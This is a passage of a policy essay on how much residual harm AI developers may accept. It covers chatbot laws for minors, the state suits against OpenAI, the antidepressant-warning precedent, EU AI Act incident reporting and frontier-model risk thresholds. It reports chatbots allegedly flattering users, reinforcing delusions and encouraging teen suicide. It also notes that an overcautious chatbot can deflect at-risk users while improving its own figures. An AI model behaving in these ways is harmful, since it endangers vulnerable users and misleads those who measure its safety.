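Less than a year later, California replaced SB 243's rules on minors with Adam's Law, apparently named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it with other bills on children's internet use. By default, a child may use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. A company must also assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot to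 children. According to a California State Assembly analysis, business groups called the bill too prescriptive and said it would burden startups disproportionately.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors, including flattery and claims to have emotions, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* reports that supporters cited cases in which chatbots allegedly pushed teenagers towards suicide.

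The eight states that sued OpenAI accuse it of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then reinforcing their delusions and giving them dangerous medical advice. They want a court to change how ChatGPT treats young users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want limits on OpenAI's development of self-improving AI, a demand that has little to do with teenagers in crisis. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that "no system can be perfect". That is true, but the states can't tell from it which failures the company had accepted.

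### How a death can distort judgment

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked students to rate decisions such as a physician's choice to operate on a man with heart disease. The operation kills 8% of patients. The students had all the information the physician had, but they rated the decision more highly when the patient survived. When asked, they generally said that outcomes should not affect their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and also found the bias.

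The experiment excludes the main good reason to judge a decision by its result, which is that the result can reveal something new. Outsiders don't know everything OpenAI knows about ChatGPT, so a death can reasonably make them suspect a weakness that the company hasn't disclosed. The bias is easier to identify if two developers use the same safeguards and get the same test results, but only one has a user who dies. It would be a mistake to condemn that developer's decision to release its chatbot while approving the other's.

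The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more weight to a particular person than to people described only by statistics. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 for completing a survey and invited them to donate some of it to a children's charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43.

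Later studies cast doubt on this effect. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The experiments measured donations, not regulators' decisions. Outcome bias is therefore a better-supported explanation for overreaction to a chatbot death than sympathy for a named victim. A named case may deserve more attention than a statistic because its chat records can show how a safeguard failed.

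### Good reasons to act on an unchanged rate

Developers owe more to some users than to others. A 15-year-old is less able than an adult to recognise that a chatbot is flattering him or to stop talking to it, and a suicidal adult may be unable to weigh risks when it matters most. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI accepts part of this argument by putting teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict. A rate of harmful responses that is tolerable for adults asking about recipes could be too high for children asking about suicide.

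The lack of consent strengthens this argument. Unlike a patient who signs the natalizumab form, a teenager who clicks through terms of use has not accepted a known risk that the chatbot will encourage self-harm, and his parents may not know he uses it.

A cheap safeguard can also be worth adding at any failure rate. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. By that standard, a safeguard that costs $2 million a year is worth it if it prevents one death every six years and has no serious side effects. This was equally true before the teenager died, so a developer shouldn't reject the safeguard merely because the death drew attention to it.

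Public trust is a weaker reason to act, because a visible change can reassure people without protecting anyone. But a developer that does nothing after a death may lose the trust of users who would have benefited from its product. Legislators who don't trust companies may also write broader rules than the evidence supports. Justine Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, has already made this complaint about New York's law, telling the Associated Press that several of its categories are broadly worded or undefined.

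### Adding a safeguard without conceding the argument

If a developer claims in its safety case that at most 1% of responses to suicidal users are harmful, and a new safeguard reduces the rate from 0.8% to 0.5%, the claim was true before and after the change. The developer can therefore improve the product without conceding that it was unacceptably dangerous.

Under US federal rules, a plaintiff can't use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or that its product was defective, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, where the plaintiff need not prove negligence. A chatbot company sued in California therefore has some reason to fear that a jury will treat a new safeguard as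 an admission that the product was defective.

A new safeguard counts against the old argument in one situation. The British criterion requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. If a developer could easily have added parental alerts two years earlier, adding them now suggests that its earlier risk was higher than the criterion allowed, whatever the rate was. Whether it was too high depends on what the developer knew and could do at the time.

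The safeguard also needs testing. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says ChatGPT estimates age from signals such as the times of day a person is active, and adults it misclassifies can confirm their age with a selfie. The announcement gives no error rate. Suppose 10 million of 100 million users are minors, and the software identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would put 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults in the restricted version and leave 1 million minors in the adult version. According to a Reuters report in ARY News, *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI was also preparing to allow adult content. If it did, the million minors the software missed could be worse off than before, even though most minors would be safer.

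OpenAI tested its May 2026 change more thoroughly. ChatGPT now keeps short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious danger so that it can recognise a risk that builds across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. To check for a side effect, OpenAI also compared ordinary responses with and without the summaries, and found that users had no meaningful preference.

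But, as with its October 2025 figures, OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. A 50% increase in safe responses could be a rise from 60% to 90%, which would cut failures by three-quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by only an eighth. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and an error could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary request as a sign of danger.

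The new state laws may also interfere with this safeguard. Adam's Law turns off a chatbot's lasting memory for children by default, with some exceptions from age 16. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's emotional and physical health. Removing memory may make a child less attached to a chatbot, but it may also stop the chatbot from connecting today's question about pills with yesterday's talk of suicide. OpenAI says its summaries are temporary and separate from general memory, so the laws may allow them. If they don't, OpenAI's test results with summaries won't apply to the children affected.

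### The antidepressant warning

A precaution can cause harm by keeping people away from something that helps them. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25. The FDA based the original warning on combined data from 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients, which is far more evidence than a single death provides. About 4% of those taking antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide, but the trials were too small to show whether the drugs increased or reduced suicides.

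The FDA wanted its antidepressant warning to make doctors watch young patients more closely, not stop treating them. Morrato and colleagues (2008) found that doctors did not see these patients more often after the warning, but several studies found that fewer young people received antidepressants.

One of the largest studies, *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior after FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu and colleagues, 2014), used records from 11 US health plans, covering about 1.1 million adolescents and 1.4 million young adults. It compared what happened in each group after the warnings with a projection of the trend from before them.

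| Difference from the projected trend in the second year | Adolescents | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant use | 31% lower | 24% lower |
| Poisonings with psychiatric drugs | 22% higher | 34% higher |
| Deaths by suicide | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Lu and colleagues used the poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts because hospitals often fail to record whether an injury was deliberate. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) objected that some such poisonings are accidental, that most suicide attempts don't involve these drugs, and that other national data showed no similar rise in attempts. Lu and colleagues' reason is understandable, but the number of poisonings is still not a reliable measure of suicide attempts.

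The evidence on deaths is even more disputed. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) reported that US youth suicides rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004, and that antidepressant prescriptions for young people fell by about 22% after the warnings. But the boxed warning came only in October 2004, so it could not have caused most of that year's rise. Lu and colleagues (2020) compared suicides among Americans aged 10 to 24 with the falling trend before the warnings, and estimated nearly 6,000 additional deaths from 2005 to 2010. That estimate holds only if suicides would otherwise have kept falling. Suicide was also becoming more common among middle-aged adults, whom the warning did not cover, so something else may have ended the decline.

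Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 studies and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. They concluded that the warnings had reduced depression care and that suicide attempts and deaths had risen. The review included some of the reviewers' own studies, and combining studies doesn't remove a weakness they share, such as the assumption that earlier trends would have continued without the warnings.

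Prescribing clearly fell, but it is not well established that suicides rose. The warning is still a strong counterexample to the idea that acting is always the cautious choice. It was well founded and addressed a real risk, but it reduced treatment, apparently without bringing the closer monitoring that was supposed to make treatment safer. Two decades later, researchers still disagree about whether it saved lives or led to more deaths.

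### What happens when people lose a chatbot

There appear to be no studies of chatbot restrictions comparable to the antidepressant studies. The closest evidence comes from companion apps. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, an app that lets users create an AI companion, removed erotic role-play. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) examined users' Reddit posts and found more negative emotion and more talk of mental health problems after the change. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else. *Deletion, Departure, Death* (Banks, 2024) surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. Some grieved as they would for a person, while others weren't much affected or tried to recreate their companion on another app.

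The two studies make it plausible that a sudden withdrawal could harm some of the people a developer is trying to protect. However, neither measured suicide attempts, and people who post about a lost companion or answer a survey about it are probably more attached than most users. Users who move to another app may find weaker safeguards there. Character.AI's gradual reduction in hours was a sensible way to limit the shock, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users about two weeks' notice.

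Restricting a chatbot may also take help away from some users. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, so these students might have recovered without it.

A chatbot that responds to any mention of suicide by giving a crisis line and ending the conversation would score well on a test for harmful advice. Some users would call the line. Others might stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot, which would improve the developer's figures while leaving those users at greater risk. Grading the chatbot's responses wouldn't show which had happened, so the developer would also need to track what happened to users afterward.

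Researchers could use age limits to measure the effects of a ban. On November 25, 2025, 17-year-olds lost open-ended chats on Character.AI, while 18-year-olds kept them. The two groups are otherwise similar, so researchers could compare how each group's emergency visits for self-harm changed after that date. They would need the company's help to identify users, and enough users to detect a small difference. They would also need to check how many 17-year-olds got around the ban by lying about their age or switching to another app.

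## Harms from the most capable AI models

California's and New York's chatbot laws regulate how a product treats individual users. The European Union's AI Act also regulates the models behind such products. The most capable models could contribute to much larger harms, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. The Act leaves developers to decide, at least at first, how much of that risk is acceptable.

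### Residual risk under the AI Act

The Act refers to acceptable residual risk in its rules for high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and handling emergency calls. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a company must reduce the dangers of such a system until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who decides this or by what criterion. In practice, the company decides first, and an authority may challenge its decision later.

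The company must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which comes close to requiring an accepted rate of harm. But a company can set a threshold for errors without setting one for deaths. For example, it could require its software to recognise 98% of cardiac arrests from emergency calls without anyone deciding how many deaths from the 2% it misses would be tolerable.

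Read literally, "technically feasible" is stricter than the British criterion because it makes no allowance for cost. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk partly through the British criterion, which would make cost relevant.

Article 9 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

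### Foreseen incidents and the duty to report

The Act has no exemption for harms that the company foresaw. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as do breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments to Article 3, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change this definition.

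The AI Act has no reporting exemption for expected errors, although European legislators had included one in their 2017 regulation on laboratory tests. Under that regulation, a manufacturer need not individually report an expected wrong result if it documented and quantified such errors in advance, but it must report a statistically significant rise in them. A blood test can therefore miss a fatal disease without triggering an individual report if the miss falls within the documented error rate.

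A company could still argue that a foreseen failure isn't an "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and counts a failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation as a malfunction. If the documentation for the emergency-call software gives a success rate of 98%, one missed cardiac arrest might seem to be neither an unplanned deviation nor a malfunction.

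This argument would probably fail. The draft lists misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions, without requiring that they exceed a stated error rate. In another of its examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The draft would, however, exclude harms from unexpected misuse while covering those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Foreseeing a misuse therefore makes a company more likely to have to report the resulting harm.

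Companies must report a death within 10 days of becoming aware of the incident and most other serious incidents within 15 days. They must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. They may patch the system quickly, but until they have told the authorities, they may not alter it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft treats some software updates as such alterations.

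According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, this reporting duty began on August 2, 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little effect before then. For AI medical devices, the Act will require companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A death involving breast-screening software would fall under medical device law instead.

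### What the Code of Practice requires

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely. Since August 2, 2025, their developers have had to assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers can voluntarily follow the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. According to the Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models.

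Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the Code, the developer must write scenarios in which this happens, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached. A model in a lower tier might answer textbook questions about viruses, while one in a higher tier might guide a novice through the laboratory work. The developer must justify why the risk at its model's tier is acceptable, with a safety margin because tests may understate what the model can do and people may get around the safeguards. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

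The developer doesn't have to set an accepted rate of harm. It can express its risk estimate as a range of percentages or as a word such as "moderate", and it chooses the acceptance criteria itself. By the time it releases the model, it must give the AI Office a report justifying its decision, but it doesn't need the office's approval.

The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted such a list too. This is the most useful requirement for judging a later harm, because the developer has to commit to those conditions before it knows what will happen.

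The Code's reporting deadlines resemble those for high-risk systems, with an added deadline for cyberattacks. They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
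| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must report a harm if there is a reasonable suspicion that its model caused it, and, as with drug reactions, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, any failed safeguards and any related near misses. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the Commission's form for these reports.

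The Code has no exemption for foreseen harms either, and the duty to report isn't limited to catastrophes. If a developer reasonably suspected that its chatbot had contributed to one user's suicide, it would have to report the death within 10 days, no matter how rarely the chatbot gave bad responses.

### When a developer must reassess its model

It is less clear whether the developer's justification for accepting a risk can still hold after the accepted harm occurs. Under the Code, a developer must redo its full risk assessment and update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that justification. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one, a significant change in the model's abilities or use, better testing methods, and any condition the developer listed in advance.

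On a strict reading, every serious incident is such a ground, so every death would reopen the argument. A developer could reply that a harm it had predicted doesn't undermine the argument if it occurs as often as predicted. A neighbouring rule in the Code, on the developer's general framework for managing risk, supports this reply. Under that rule, an incident prompts a review if it is likely to indicate that the risk is unacceptable. But the drafters did not include this qualification in the list for individual models.

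The looser reading makes more sense for a model with hundreds of millions of users. If every suspected death required a full assessment, the developer would be constantly reassessing the model for epidemics and cyberattacks because of incidents unrelated to either. But the looser reading should be available only to a developer that wrote down the harm and its expected frequency beforehand, because otherwise the developer could claim to have foreseen any death.

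Developers must continuously take incidents into account, and for their most capable models they generally have to give the AI Office an updated report every six months. If a developer responds to an incident by materially changing the model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It can keep the old version available in the meantime if the risk remains acceptable, but it has to restrict or withdraw the model if necessary to keep the risk acceptable. The FAA made a similar judgment when it left the 737 MAX flying during its review.

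### The developers' own frameworks

Developers had started writing their own rules before the Code existed. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used capability as a proxy for risk. Once a model could do something dangerous enough, the company would presume the risk was unacceptable until it had added safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the points at which risks would become unacceptable without safeguards.

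Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept revising their safety frameworks. In the versions in force in mid-2025, Anthropic committed to keeping catastrophic risk below "acceptable levels", OpenAI required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind required an adequate safety case for each dangerous capability that a model had reached. None of the companies gave a number for how often a catastrophe could happen.

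All three companies also accepted the remaining risk themselves, without involving the people who might die in an epidemic or an attack. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer made the decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he appointed made it, overseen by a board committee. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body made it.

The frameworks gave more guidance on weaknesses in safeguards than on deaths. Anthropic planned procedures for serious safeguard failures, including restricting access to a model in an emergency. Google DeepMind planned to update its safety cases after release as testers found problems and its understanding of the threats changed.

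OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The death of one ChatGPT user was therefore outside its scope. Such a death was not part of the residual risk OpenAI accepted under the framework, because OpenAI never used the framework to assess that risk.

Even the capability thresholds can be hard to apply. Pistillo reports the criticism that reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase in OpenAI's first framework. He wants standards bodies to break each dangerous capability into the smaller skills a model would need first, so that outsiders could more easily check how close a model is to having that capability. This would make the thresholds clearer, but it would not provide an estimate of how much harm to expect from a model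 that crossed one.

### Numerical risk thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose stating directly how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might limit how much a model can raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. According to Pistillo, supporters of such limits want outsiders to be able to check whether a company has kept to its framework.

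Numerical estimates would also let regulators add up the risks from different developers. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that their model enables an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is about 1%. A regulator could decide how much total risk is tolerable and divide it among the developers. It can't do this if developers describe their risks only with words like "moderate" or "acceptable".

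The main objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. An invented calculation for one type of attack shows why:

- 100 people a year seriously attempt it.
- 10% of them use the model.
- The safeguards fail to stop 5% of those who use it.
- The model's help raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point.

Multiplying these gives 0.005 additional attacks a year, or one every 200 years. But each input is close to a guess. If all four are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the true rate is either one attack every two and a half years or one every 16,200 years. Some of the errors would probably cancel out, but even a ninefold error in either direction would leave a range from one attack in 22 years to one in 1,800. A threshold of one in 1,000 years would fall inside that range, so the estimate couldn't show whether the model met it.

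Aviation can use its one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures because engineers can measure how often many of the parts fail and combine the results. Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for frontier AI because they tend to argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one step in the argument for their safety. Without comparable knowledge of how a model works, a developer has much less evidence for estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure.

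A developer could also choose inputs that give the answer it wants, but outsiders can check the inputs if the developer writes them down. The FAA's critics could compare its assumption about 737 MAX pilots with what the pilots had done, which would not have been possible if the FAA had written only a word such as "moderate".

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. They also think regulators should eventually set the limits on risk. This is a reasonable compromise for epidemics and other catastrophes without a track record, but it is too cautious for common harms such as fraud, where developers can already count how often their safeguards fail and could publish a tolerable failure rate.

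### Mass-casualty events and individual misuse

Suppose a developer argues that its model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. That averages to at most 0.1 deaths a year, which sounds far better than the record of most car manufacturers. But almost every year will have no deaths, and the developer expects at most 0.001 attacks in a decade. If one happens, the developer can't count it as an expected failure, because it expected none.

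As with the mixed-up screening scores, a flaw in the argument is usually a much more probable explanation than a one-in-10,000 event, although the developer could insist that this was bad luck, which is logically possible. Re-examining a sound argument and restricting the model for a few months would cost money and deprive people of a useful product, but that is much less serious than the second attack that could follow if a flaw were left in place.

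A mass-casualty event doesn't automatically refute a developer's safety case. The safety case might claim that the model gives no significant help beyond what is freely available. That claim could still be true if the attackers used the model only to translate a textbook, which they could have done with other software. Investigators would have to establish what the attackers used the model for from their conversations with it, and someone other than the developer should also read those conversations.

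Individual misuse can be different, because a severe harm may be consistent with the accepted failure rate. Suppose people ask a model to write fraudulent messages 2 million times a year, and the developer has published an accepted failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The developer then expects the model to help with about 2,000 of these requests. If one of the messages costs a retired man his savings, the claim about the failure rate will still be true, as it was for the missed cancers. If the count rises to 3,000 with the same number of requests, chance can't plausibly explain the increase, and the developer should reopen its argument for accepting the risk.

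The man may reasonably reply that he never agreed to bear that risk, and that the rate should have been lower. The count can't show whether he is right. If the model wrote the message because a software update had switched off its safeguards for a day, his loss wouldn't fall within the accepted failure rate.

Developers can't wait to count catastrophes, so they have to learn from near misses. If a safety case claims that even experts would need months to get past the safeguards and obtain complete instructions for a biological weapon, and a tester does it in an afternoon, the claim is false even though nobody has been hurt. The developer should reopen the safety case as urgently as if someone had used the instructions.
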